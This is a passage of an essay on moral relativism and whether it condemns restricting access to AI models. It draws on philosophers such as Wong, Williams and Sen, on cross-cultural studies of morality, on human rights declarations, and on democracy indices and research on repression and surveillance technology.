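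Other critics ask which group's standards count. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued that people within a culture disagree about morality, that cultures borrow from one another, and that an outsider who reports what "they" believe has often listened to only some of them. Gowans adds that people belong to many groups at once. Suppose the widow's family are Confucians in the United States, where most of their neighbours think a care home is fine. The son then belongs to a country and a tradition whose standards lead to opposite answers.

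Wong would say that the family are not mistaken, because they are following the values of a group they really belong to. But they also belong to the other group, and according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book has no worked-out account of what is true for people who belong to both. A relativist could instead make moral truth relative to each individual, but then the son could no longer be wrong by a standard he shares with others, and allowing for that kind of error was supposed to be the theory's advantage.

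A country is often a poor candidate for a moral framework, because its citizens share a border and a government but may agree about little. Anyone who says of a whole country that an act is "right for them" has to explain why the views of the government's supporters, rather than those of its prisoners, count as the country's views.

Another objection is that relativism eliminates the disagreement it was meant to explain. If one person means "wrong by our code" and the other means "permissible by ours", both can be right, just as two people in different cities can both be right when one says it is raining and the other says it isn't. A relativist may answer that the conflict is practical, since a married couple from the two societies would still have to decide where the husband's mother will live.

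Outside philosophy, the most common objection to moral relativism is that the Holocaust was wrong, whatever any society thought. Relativists reply that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. But a critic can reasonably answer that she is more certain the Holocaust was wrong than she is of any premise in the argument for relativism, so if the two conflict, she should give up the premise.

### How far societies differ

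All of this would matter much less if descriptive relativism were false, and the evidence for it is mixed. Some apparent moral differences are really differences of factual belief. Rachels imagined a society whose members refuse to eat cows because they believe the souls of dead people live in them. They may agree with everyone else that it is wrong to eat a person, and disagree only about whether cows have human souls.

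In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for moral agreement in the written records of 60 societies from six regions of the world. They chose societies for which an archive held at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics from 603 sources. They checked each paragraph for evidence that people saw any of seven kinds of behaviour as morally good or bad: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property.

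They found 962 such judgements, and 961 were favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft as a sign of fearlessness, although seven other paragraphs showed them approving of respect for property. The records did not mention every behaviour in every society. The team found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, of helping family in 47, and of fair division in only nine. They attribute much of this variation to thin records, since they tended to find more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs.

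Two authors did the first round of coding. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had marked as relevant. The two sets of codes agreed moderately well overall but poorly on fair division, and the three coders resolved their differences through discussion. They never disagreed about whether a paragraph showed approval or disapproval, so the coding probably did not cause the lopsided result.

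The breadth of the study's categories limits what its result shows. "Returning favours and injuries" covered both forgiveness and revenge. Property rights appeared nearly everywhere, but societies differed over who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people. A society that protected a slaveholder's title and one that freed his slaves could both count as respecting property. The study also left out sex and the treatment of the dead. The psychologist Paul Bloom noted in a published comment that people have strong moral views about both.

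Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank the seven values when they conflict. They had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others put the group first. Wong, who also commented on the study, gave an example from within a single tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both men valued family and justice, so the study's count would not have shown the difference between them.

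The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, measured people's moral priorities. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The team collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

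The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers, which produced three clusters. The "Western" cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the "Eastern" one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" one consisted largely of Latin America and countries with French influence. People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for saving the young, while those in the Southern cluster had a stronger one and also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets.

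The volunteers were not representative of their countries, because they had internet access, had found the site themselves, and were disproportionately young men. A quick choice in a game may also be weak evidence of what someone would do, or would defend after thinking about it. Japan and Saudi Arabia were in the same cluster despite having very different governments and religions, so countries in the same cluster don't necessarily share a morality.

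Together, the two studies suggest that societies approve of many of the same things but weigh them differently. Wong would expect this, but someone who believes in one true morality could expect it too. Neither study could show which weights are correct, or whether any are, because whether people agree on an opinion doesn't establish whether it is true. The studies also provide little evidence about political values, which researchers study in other ways, such as through surveys of support for democracy.

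### Why relativism does not make all values equal

Most academic philosophers disagree with relativists and accept or lean towards moral realism, the view that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone believes. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62 percent of the 1,719 who answered the question took this position, while 26 percent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. The second group includes relativists, but also people who think that all moral judgements are false or that they only express attitudes. Relativism wasn't an option in a more detailed question about the nature of morality.

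These figures are weak evidence about who is right. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that only 23 percent of the 7,685 philosophers they invited completed the survey. They invited only philosophers who published in English or worked in mainly English-speaking countries, and included no questions from non-Western traditions. They don't claim that the majority opinion among philosophers is likely to be true. But the survey makes it hard to say that philosophers have shown there are no moral facts and that only uneducated people still believe in them.

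Ordinary opinion is more divided. In experiments that Gowans reviews, people were more likely to think that only one side could be right in a moral dispute about robbery than in one about abortion. They were less likely to think so when the two sides came from very different cultures.

The equal-validity thesis has few defenders, even among relativists. Wong rejects it because he thinks some moralities are inadequate. The American Anthropological Association came closest to an official endorsement in 1947, during the United Nations debate on human rights, when it declared that there was no way to show that one culture's values were better than another's. That claim is weaker than equal validity, because two things may be impossible to rank without being equally good.

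Metaethical relativism doesn't imply the thesis that all moral frameworks are equally good, and fits badly with it. "Equally good" is a ranking, just as "better" is, and a ranking needs a standard. If the standard comes from one society's framework, that framework will usually rank above its rivals. If the standard is independent of all frameworks, then so is the truth of at least one value judgement, which relativists deny. Harman's train analogy illustrates the same point. Without a frame of reference, it is meaningless to say that one passenger is moving faster than another or that they are moving at the same speed.

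The equal-validity thesis also has a consequence that few people would accept on reflection. If all value systems are equally good, then a society's values after it gives up slavery are no better than its values before. A relativist can avoid this conclusion, because she can judge both sets of values by her own framework or the society's.

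## Whether relativism rules out restricting access

A relativist can make a serious case against restricting access to AI. Suppose Anthropic refused Beijing access to Mythos because it judged the Chinese Communist Party's values to be bad. It would be using standards that most Americans share and the Party rejects. If no standard stands above both, Anthropic's control of the model lets it refuse access but doesn't make its judgement right. Powerful countries have also made such judgements before, usually to their own advantage. European empires justified much of what they took by claiming that the people they took it from were inferior. The relativist concludes that a country with no neutral standard and a stake in the outcome should stop ranking others and offer AI to everyone on the same terms.

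How much of this holds up depends on which version of relativism the objector has in mind.

### What each version would forbid

Descriptive relativism, the claim that societies disagree about morals, doesn't help the objector, because that disagreement alone gives a seller no reason either to sell or to refuse. People who favour restrictions often start from the same fact. Altman, for example, assumes that values differ when he warns about those who "don't share our values".

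An official who accepts metaethical relativism can still restrict access to AI, but she can't claim to be a neutral judge. For example, an American official can condemn a government for jailing its critics and refuse it access for that reason. She has to admit, however, that her judgement is true only relative to a liberal framework, and that a Chinese official who condemns her refusal may be speaking just as truly relative to his own.

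The objector might reply that the official should use the standards of the people she is judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this agent relativism and contrasts it with the more common appraiser relativism, in which people judge others by their own standards. Agent relativism would stop the official from condemning Chinese censors by American standards. But the refusal to sell is an American act, so under agent relativism, American standards determine whether it is wrong.

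Relativism may still make people more tolerant in practice. The encyclopedia cites studies in which people who accepted relativism tended to be more tolerant, and people who regarded a moral issue as objective tended to be less tolerant about it. These are correlations, and an open-minded temperament could cause both the relativism and the tolerance. Even if accepting relativism made export officials more willing to share AI, relativism would not give them a reason to share it.

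Only normative relativism, which forbids both judging and interfering, or the equal-validity thesis would condemn the restriction. Refusing to sell may not count as interference, because a company that withholds its model leaves the other country living as it did before. A government that also stops third countries from selling comes closer to interfering. But anyone who refuses on grounds of values is judging, so normative relativism would still condemn the reason for the refusal.

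### Williams on the duty not to interfere

In the chapter on relativism in *Morality* (1972), the British philosopher Bernard Williams set out a popular form of the view in three steps. It holds that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", that what is right for a society is what helps it to function, and that people in one society are therefore wrong to condemn or interfere with the values of another. This is inconsistent, because "wrong" in the last step has to mean wrong for everyone, and the first step excludes that meaning.

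Williams's example is human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa. A relativist says that the practice was right for the Ashanti, then that it was simply right, and concludes that the British had no business interfering. But as a relativist, she can only say that leaving the Ashanti alone was right for Britain, meaning good for the functioning of British society. Williams says that people who object to the interference mean more than this, and that the claim about Britain is doubtful anyway. The same reasoning would turn "America is wrong to withhold its models from countries with other values" into "withholding them is bad for America". That may be true, but it is a claim about American interests, and supporters of the chip controls believe the opposite.

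The second step depends on what it means for a society to survive. If a society is defined by its values, it has to keep them to survive, by definition. But the people and their descendants can usually survive a change of values. Williams mentions Welsh nationalists who sometimes gave the impression that forgetting the Welsh language would literally kill the Welsh. A government that calls foreign pressure a threat to the nation's existence may be making a similar mistake, when the real threat is to its own hold on power.

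Williams also tests the rule on people who have to decide what to do. The evidence of human sacrifice in the Aztec temples horrified Cortés's men, and Williams thinks it absurd to call their reaction merely parochial. He grants that someone who says the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico may be right, but replies that this is again a judgement meant to hold for everyone, and that it doesn't settle what they should have done once they were there. He asks whether a burglar who finds the homeowner trying to murder somebody must stand aside because he is trespassing.

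The burglar can see the murder happening, whereas a government that withholds AI usually acts on a forecast. The example therefore counts against the claim that a country with a bad record may never prevent a wrong, but it doesn't show how sure that country must be that a wrong is coming.

Williams accepted that countries had often interfered without understanding and been more brutal than the people they were trying to stop. He concluded only that a ban on ever interfering can't follow from the nature of morality. Anyone who wants such a ban has to defend it like any other moral rule, for instance by pointing to its effects on peace, and is then defending a rule for all societies.

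Williams did think part of relativism was worth keeping. *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on his philosophy, traces his "relativism of distance" to 1974. In what he called a notional confrontation, people know of another outlook but could not take it up. Nobody today can live as a medieval samurai, for example, and Williams thought it inappropriate to call the samurai's outlook just or unjust. In a real confrontation, people could adopt the other outlook without losing their grip on reality, and he thought moral appraisal was appropriate in those cases.

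The confrontation between the United States and China is real in Williams's sense, because many people have lived in both countries and someone brought up under one system can come to prefer the other. Some advocates of restriction fear this kind of change, since they expect other governments to copy China's politics. So even under Williams's relativism, each side may judge the other, though he warned that reason might be unable to settle such a dispute. His critics think he conceded too much to relativism. It seems possible to think that a samurai treated his peasants unjustly, even though no one today can become a samurai.

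### Tolerance as one's own value

A relativist can avoid the contradiction Williams found by not asking for a rule that binds everyone. In 1984 David Wong proposed that tolerance could rest on a principle many people already hold, that one should not interfere with people unless one could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed.

Relativism makes Wong's principle more demanding. Suppose free speech is a right in the morality that is true for Americans, while another country has an equally well-founded morality that restricts the press for the good of the community. Logic and facts would then give people in that country no reason to accept American pressure over their newspapers. An American who holds Wong's principle should not apply that pressure, and his reason comes from his own morality.

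This seems the most defensible form of the objection, and it counts against some restrictions. If the United States withheld a medical AI model from a country to force it to free its press, an American who accepted both relativism and Wong's principle would have to object.

But the argument applies only to people who accept the principle. Wong took it from Kant, who was not a relativist, so a relativist needs a different basis for it. The principle also concerns people, while those seeking access to powerful AI are often governments. For example, an interior ministry may reject a reason for denying it access that a journalist it has imprisoned would accept.

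In Carnegie Council's *Practicar la empatía estratégica y gestionar valores contrapuestos* (2026), Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, warns against confusing a regime's values with its people's. He accepts that some undemocratic governments rest on a broad, tacit consensus, and thinks outsiders would be wrong to try to change those countries' political structures unilaterally. But he wants outsiders to ask, in each case, how far the regime's values reflect the population's.

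David Wong's later argument for tolerance applies to more people. In a 2006 book and again in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), he argues that any adequate morality must include "accommodation", a commitment to peaceful and non-coercive relations with people one disagrees with, and to trying to learn from them and compromise. That would bind Beijing as well as Washington, but it relies on the part of his theory that isn't relative, the claim that every morality has to help people cooperate. Accommodation is a good reason to negotiate before restricting anything, but hardly a reason to supply a government with the means to attack its neighbours.

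### If no value system is better than another

The equal-validity thesis gives no more support to sharing AI with everyone than to restricting access, though it seems to favor sharing. People in one country might believe that they should share their best models with any government that asks, while people in another believe that they should keep such models from governments that jail their critics. If the thesis is true, the second country's values are exactly as good as the first's, so nobody can justifiably object that they are worse.

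The objector may answer that the second country violates the thesis by ranking others. It does, but ranking others is part of its value system, and the thesis was supposed to cover every value system. If he makes an exception for value systems that rank others, he excludes most of those that people have held, from Catholicism to communism, and ranks the few that remain above the rest. He could instead argue that the country is betraying its own values, such as a professed belief in open science. A relativist can fairly make that criticism, but it doesn't depend on all values being equal.

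If moral relativism is true, nobody can argue for restricting access on the premise that some governments have worse values than others. Restriction might still be justified, because a government can have reasons for it that don't involve ranking anyone's values.

### Reasons that need no ranking

A state can refuse to arm an adversary without judging the adversary's values to be worse than its own. Kant repeats a story that Francis I of France said he wanted the same thing as the emperor Charles V, which was Milan. The two rulers had much the same values, and each had good reason to keep cannon away from the other. Similarly, an AI model that finds security flaws in power-grid software is dangerous in the hands of any hostile state, whatever that state's values.

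Self-defence covers attacks on the restricting state and on allies who ask for its help, but not what a government does to its own citizens. China can also appeal to self-defence to withhold its own models or minerals from the United States. The argument is easy to apply too broadly, because almost anything that makes a rival richer also makes that rival stronger.

Governments can also hold one another to their promises. China and the United States are both parties to the treaties against torture, genocide and biological weapons. If either used AI to design a pathogen for war, other states could object that it had broken its word, without having to show that their own values were better. Relativists should find this objection easy to accept, because Harman traced an important class of moral demands to implicit agreements, and treaties are explicit agreements.

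However, a treaty binds a state only to what the treaty covers. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free expression and genuine elections, in 1998, but had not ratified it 25 years later. Governments also deny breaking their promises and limit who may check. The International Court of Justice cannot hear a case against China or the United States under the genocide treaty unless that country consents.

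A third justification is that nearly every moral code condemns certain harms. The philosophers Sissela Bok and Michael Walzer have each argued that all societies share a minimal morality. Curry and colleagues' study only partly supports this, because people can value their family and group while slaughtering outsiders.

Official declarations are more useful evidence here, at least of what governments will defend in public. In the World Conference on Human Rights' *Bangkok Declaration* (1993), ministers from Asian states, some of them dictatorships, listed foreign aggression, racism and ethnic cleansing among human rights violations and declared that no human rights violation could be justified.

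Governments can agree on a prohibition but disagree about which acts it covers. The same ministers wanted the whole world to condemn terrorism, but they distinguished it from the legitimate struggle of peoples under foreign rule, and governments often can't agree on which term fits a particular case. China describes its policy in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism, so governments that all reject persecuting minorities still disagree about whether the policy is persecution.

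These justifications mostly don't cover free speech and elections. A government could censor the news and hold no contested elections, yet torture nobody and threaten no other country. It would use AI to answer citizens' complaints and delete their posts. Anyone who wants to deny it AI for that reason has to claim that political freedom is better than what the government offers instead, which means ranking values. So someone can oppose giving China AI for fear of conquest without ranking values, but opposing it for fear that the Party would make its rule permanent usually requires a ranking, except where the Party would rule by means such as torture.

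### How scholars and states have argued it

Melville Herskovits, who wrote the anthropologists' statement of 1947, opposed the United Nations' plan for a universal declaration of human rights. He was a cultural relativist who wanted to protect colonised peoples and minorities. He argued that the supposedly universal rights were European and American ideas about the individual and private property, and would serve imperial aims. The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* explains that he wrote the 1947 statement in a personal capacity, but the association's journal published it and people later treated it as something like an official position.

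Herskovits had good reason to distrust empires. A committed imperialist's moral framework might well approve of absorbing weaker peoples, but Herskovits presumably thought it was wrong, not just wrong by anthropologists' standards.

The association's members changed course after anthropologists had begun to combine research with activism, notably on behalf of indigenous peoples. By a majority vote they adopted the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999), accepting a duty to protest when any society denies people the chance to realise their humanity. They took the Universal Declaration as their baseline and built on the treaties against torture and genocide. They kept Herskovits's respect for cultural difference, but made difference a right that everyone has, as long as people exercise it without diminishing the same capacities in others. In 2020 the association added that no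 jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of human rights on another, which brings back part of Herskovits's worry.

Governments had a similar argument in 1993, when Asian ministers met in Bangkok to prepare for that year's World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. Critics read their declaration as a list of escape clauses. The ministers stressed that all human rights are universal, though they also asked the world to bear in mind "national and regional particularities", which sounds relativist. They demanded respect for sovereignty and non-interference from every country, whatever its culture. They also discouraged any attempt to make development aid depend on a country's human rights record. A supplier that demanded political reforms in return for AI would be setting a very similar condition.

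At the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna in June 1993, China's delegation took a leading part in securing room for regional differences. The delegates nevertheless agreed, in the *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), that the universal nature of human rights was "beyond question". The declaration gives every state a duty to protect all human rights, whatever its political or cultural system, and calls their protection a legitimate concern of the international community. This is hard to reconcile with a strict rule of non-interference. But the declaration also affirms everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, which a patient in a restricted country could cite against the restrictions.

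In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) answered officials who claimed that Asians care less about freedom than about order. Sen denied that the people of Asia, about 60 percent of humanity, share any set of values that distinguishes them from everyone else. In the third century BC, the Indian emperor Ashoka had edicts in favour of tolerance carved in stone. The Mughal emperor Akbar decreed freedom of religion while the Inquisition was active in Europe. Asked how to serve a prince, Confucius advised telling him the truth even if it offended him.

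Sen didn't claim these men were democrats. Akbar, for instance, also wanted officials to forcibly return a young Hindu woman who had left her father for a Muslim lover. Sen needed to show only that ideas of freedom and tolerance have roots in Asia as well as in Europe, where Aristotle valued freedom but not for women or slaves.

Sen also argued that the people an Asian government silences are themselves Asian, so resistance to Western domination is a strange reason for silencing them. A person has a right not to be tortured whatever her citizenship, and a foreigner doesn't need the torturers' permission to help her. Sen added that nobody is obliged to seek out liberties to protect, since intervention can be useless or harmful. His historical evidence is also a problem for some advocates of restriction. If Ashoka valued tolerance, it is misleading to call tolerance a Western value or to judge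 whether a country can be trusted by its civilisation.

Sen's work also suggests how to defend a free press to people who don't value it for its own sake. He observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, whereas between 23 and 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958 to 1961. Nearly everyone thinks mass starvation is terrible, so this argument turns a dispute about values into one about causes, which is easier to settle with evidence.

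Xi Jinping proposed his Global Civilization Initiative in March 2023. The official summary, China Diplomacy's *Global Civilization Initiative*, describes peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom as common aspirations of all peoples, and says countries should not impose their own values or models on others. A month later Liu Jianchao (2023), the minister in charge of the Party's international department, wrote in *Work Actively to Implement the Global Civilization Initiative* that "No value should be above other values." Taken literally, that is very close to the equal-validity thesis. But Liu also endorsed the list of common values, and he plainly thought the rule against imposing values should override the values of any country that wanted to break it.

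On a more careful reading, people everywhere share these values but may rank them differently, and no country should force its ranking on the rest. David Wong could accept much of that view.

In a report written with the foreign ministry's support, the China Institute of International Studies (2026) also holds that no civilisation is superior to another. Its researchers count political systems as part of a civilisation, and they dismiss the contrast between democracy and authoritarianism as a false narrative. On their definition, anyone who accepts that Chinese culture is as good as any other must also accept that one-party rule is as good as any other system. But a reader can accept the claim about culture and reject the one about one-party rule, because a country can change its political system and keep its culture, as South Korea did when it moved from military rule to democracy in the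 late 1980s.

These governments, then, are mostly asserting a universal rule of non-interference rather than relativism. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has accused some countries of imposing their values and forming exclusive "small circles" under the pretext of "de-risking", a Western term for reducing dependence on China. This accuses them of breaking a rule that binds everyone. The rule may be a good one, but people who appeal to it can't also maintain that no country may hold another to a standard the other rejects. The rule also applies only loosely to AI restrictions. A country doesn't impose its values on anyone by keeping its chips at home, though it does try to if it offers them in return for freer elections.

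### What is left of the objection

Relativists are right to distrust judgments that benefit the people making them. When American officials and AI companies decide that their main rival has the worst values, that conclusion suits them best, and they can't step outside their own upbringing to check it. The same is true of officials in Beijing. This is a reason to look hard for evidence against one's own side, and to ask whether a foreign practice is dangerous or only unfamiliar. Brian Wong treats such humility as the first requirement of pluralism, but he rejects what he calls "anything-goes relativism".

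Those who restrict access also owe the other side reasons it could accept, at least if they hold something like David Wong's principle, as many liberals do. "You don't share our values" is a poor reason by this test. "This model can break into power grids, and we can't check what you would do with it" is much better, because a Chinese official could give the same reason for keeping a similar model from the Pentagon. He might still reject it in public as a bargaining tactic, so the test has to be whether a reasonable person in his position could accept it. Some restrictions will fail this test, and a government that imposes one anyway is relying on a disputed ranking of values and should be more certain of its case.

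Rejecting relativism doesn't justify the restriction either, though people who reject it sometimes suppose that it does. Even if moral realism is correct, and governments ought not to jail their critics whatever anyone believes, it doesn't follow that other countries ought to withhold AI from a government that does. The restriction might free none of the prisoners, and might deprive their families of better medical care. A realist can also believe that tolerance is an objective duty, and liberals have drawn on Locke and Mill to argue for it. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone believes, Americans can be mistaken about them too, and a realist in Beijing may be equally confident that he knows them.

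## Measuring values and testing whether they predict misuse

A seller who refuses to sell AI to a government because of that government's values needs a way to measure those values, and evidence that governments with worse scores are more likely to do what the seller fears. Political scientists have worked on both problems for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

### What the indices record

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, scores 179 countries from 0 to 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index. To score well, a country needs free and fair elections, equal civil liberties, courts and a legislature that can restrain the executive, and freedom to speak, publish and organise. Most of the data comes from researchers who know the country well. Typically, five or more of them rate each indicator independently, and V-Dem publishes a range of uncertainty around the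 result.

Freedom House, a nonprofit in Washington, gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Outside analysts make the first assessment, expert advisers and regional specialists check it, and they all agree on the published score with Freedom House's staff, according to its *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026). The criteria come largely from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. US government grants paid for most of Freedom House's work for many years, but private donors paid for all of the latest edition. China imposed sanctions on the organisation in 2019.

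The World Values Survey has polled samples of ordinary people since 1981 about family, religion, trust, work and politics. It doesn't give countries an overall score, and democracies don't always compare well on individual questions. In the 2017–2022 round, about 64 percent of Chinese respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 37 percent of Americans. Some Chinese respondents may have answered guardedly, though that is a bigger problem for questions about the Communist Party than for questions about strangers.

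Of the four things that "national values" can mean, the survey measures what a public believes, while V-Dem and Freedom House measure institutions and, to some extent, how rulers behave. None of them measures rulers' aims or how AI developers work. A public can also disagree with its institutions in a democracy. According to the Pew Research Center, roughly seven in ten Americans are dissatisfied with how their democracy is working.

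The latest scores are for 2025. The V-Dem figures below come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), and most of the others come from Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). The Taipei Times (2026) reported Freedom House's score for Taiwan.

| | V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | V-Dem rank, out of 179 | Freedom House (0 to 100) |
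|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.70 | 29 | 93 |
| United States | 0.57 | 51 | 81 |
| Russia | 0.06 | 162 | 12 |
| China | 0.04 | 171 | 9 |

The American score on V-Dem's index was 0.75 in 2024. The new score has considerable uncertainty, with a low estimate of 0.51 and a high one of 0.62, but even the high estimate is well below the 2024 score. Only 36 of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly country scores, which go back to 1789, show a bigger one-year drop. The experts saw most of the damage in the limits on presidential power, the rule of law, civil liberties and freedom of expression. Their ratings of elections hardly changed, partly because V-Dem rates the conduct of elections only in years when a country holds one.

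On Freedom House's scale, the United States lost only three points in 2025, and 12 over two decades under presidents of both parties. The change in 2025 therefore looks like a collapse on V-Dem's index but a small decline on Freedom House's. China scores far lower than the United States on both, and no plausible correction would close that gap. But a rule requiring a score of at least, say, 0.6 on V-Dem's index would have passed the United States in 2024 and failed it in 2025.

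The scores also do not follow alliances. The United Arab Emirates, an American partner with large ambitions in AI, scores 0.08, barely more than Russia. India scores 0.26. Nord and colleagues classify it as an autocracy, while Freedom House has rated it "Partly Free" since 2021.

Taiwan is the best single piece of evidence that institutions matter more than culture. Most of its people have ancestors from the mainland and speak Mandarin, and Taiwan and China are both in the "Confucian" group on the World Values Survey's cultural map. Yet they are 0.66 apart on V-Dem's scale. Taiwan was a dictatorship under martial law until 1987, and its government imprisoned and executed thousands of suspected opponents. Within about a decade it was holding free presidential elections, a normal pace for constitutional change but a very fast one for cultural change.

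The comparison between Taiwan and mainland China is still only one case. Taiwan had grown much richer than the mainland by the time it democratised, depended on American protection, and had spent 50 years under Japanese rule. The comparison may help explain where a country's score comes from, but it doesn't test whether the score predicts misuse.

### How much harm at home and harm abroad should count

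Suppose that researchers could score states perfectly for the harm they do, from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst. State X scores 8 for harm to its own people and 3 for harm abroad. State Y scores 3 at home and 7 abroad. Anyone who wants to call one of them worse has to decide how much each kind of harm counts. If harm at home gets a share *w* of the weight and harm abroad gets the rest, the totals are:

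- X: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*
- Y: 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*

X is worse only if 3 + 5*w* is greater than 7 − 4*w*, so *w* must be more than 4/9, or about 44 percent. With equal weights X is worse, by 5.5 to 5. If harm abroad gets 60 percent of the weight, Y is worse, by 5.4 to 5. Two people can agree about every fact and still rank the states differently if they choose different weights. But if one state scores worse on both kinds of harm, it ranks worse under any weights.

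In an online discussion comparing the United States with China, one participant wanted numbers that nobody could manipulate, and chose a country's imprisonment rate and the number of people it kills in foreign wars. The United States does worse on both. It imprisons people at roughly five times China's official rate, and millions died in the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

Others objected to both numbers. A Chinese citizen who has never been imprisoned may still be unable to found a political party, read foreign news or register as a resident of the city where she works. China's official prison count also leaves out people awaiting trial and people detained in the Xinjiang camps. The participant who proposed the measure eventually agreed that imprisonment was a weaker signal than it had seemed. War deaths are also hard to assign, since China was a major combatant in Korea, and a low count may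 only mean that a country couldn't fight far from home.

The dispute is partly about *w*. A Uyghur in exile and an Iraqi who lost her family to American bombs may have good reasons for choosing different values of *w*, and I know of no index they could use to determine which value is right.

 

However, an official licensing a particular product seldom needs the total score, because the weight each score deserves depends largely on what the product can do. Governments use crowd-surveillance software almost entirely on people within their own borders, so the score for harm at home is the relevant one. For a model that breaks into foreign power grids, the score for harm abroad matters more.

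### Repression at home

In 2004 the political scientists Christian Davenport and David Armstrong published a study of 147 countries from 1976 to 1996. They compared each country's level of democracy with how widely its government tortured, killed, imprisoned or abducted people, allowing for other influences such as wealth, population and war. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that each step towards democracy reduces repression by about the same amount. Davenport and Armstrong used methods that let the relationship take any shape, and found that more democracy made no detectable difference to repression below a certain level, above which repression fell roughly in line with each further step.

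Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues reached a similar result in 2005. Only the most democratic states had better human rights records, and becoming more democratic without reaching full democracy didn't improve them. Real competition between parties seemed to matter more than the other features they examined.

If this is right, the difference between Russia's 0.06 and the Emirates' 0.08 predicts nothing useful. The informative comparison is between full democracies and all other states. A fall from near the top of the scale could also be more significant than an equally large fall lower down, which is a reason to take the American decline seriously. (Both studies used an older index called Polity, so their threshold has no exact equivalent on V-Dem's scale.)

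Some of the link between democracy and repression is true by definition. V-Dem lowers a country's score when its government violates civil liberties, so a low score partly reflects the repression it is used to predict. In 2014, Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones tested how well the usual explanations for repression predicted it in data that their statistical models had not yet seen. Democracy predicted some kinds of repression much better than others, which they attributed to overlap between the definitions of democracy and repression. Features of a country's legal system predicted repression well. An official who wants a forecast might therefore learn more from the independence of a country's judges than from its overall democracy score.

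The overlap is less of a problem for the worst crimes. Barbara Harff studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997 to see which led to genocide or the mass killing of political opponents. Once a crisis had begun, the risk was about three and a half times as high under an autocracy as under a democracy.

Evidence about AI itself is newer and mostly concerns facial recognition. In "AI-tocracy", published in 2023, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced protest, the economists used the weather, because people protest less in heavy rain. Fine weather increased protest less in places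 that had already invested in the technology than in places that hadn't.

The firms also benefited. In the two years after winning a government contract, they produced about 49 percent more software than before, including products for ordinary customers. Repression and innovation reinforced each other, contrary to the idea that a police state can't keep up in technology.

Those cameras use an earlier generation of AI, and they didn't end protest in China. Freedom House describes Chinese officials cracking down on small but multiplying protests in 2025. Newer models can help with other parts of repression. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning a user with apparent links to the Chinese government who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system to track Uyghurs' movements.

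Beraja and his colleagues also studied international sales of facial recognition AI, and found 201 export deals by Chinese firms and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They were not more likely to buy AI from the United States, or other advanced technology from China. Low prices alone don't easily explain this pattern, which suggests that many buyers wanted the technology for political control.

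Owning the technology is a much weaker sign of bad intentions. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance in 2019. They included 51 percent of the liberal democracies but only 37 percent of the closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford more cameras, and 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders were on the list. By 2022 Feldstein's count had risen to 97 of 179 countries. The index counts countries that have the equipment, whether they use it to find stolen cars or to follow dissidents.

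Spyware that takes over a person's phone is closer to misuse, although police also use it against real criminals. In 2023 Feldstein and his colleague Brian Kot found that at least 74 governments had bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from phones since 2011. The buyers were 44 autocracies and 30 democracies, out of about 90 of each worldwide, or roughly half of the autocracies and a third of the democracies. Autocracies were more likely to buy these tools, but regime type does not reliably separate buyers from non-buyers.

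Democracies have continued to buy spyware. In 2025 the US immigration service revived a contract with Paragon, a spyware maker, that the previous administration had put on hold. The same year an Italian parliamentary committee confirmed that the country's intelligence services had used Paragon's product, with legal authorisation, on activists who rescue migrants at sea. Italy differs from China in that a parliamentary committee could investigate and publish its findings, but it did so too late to protect the activists' phones.

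### Harm abroad

The link between regime type and harm to foreigners is much weaker. Democracies rarely fight one another, which is one of the better-supported findings in political science, but most researchers don't find that they treat non-democracies much more peacefully than other states do.

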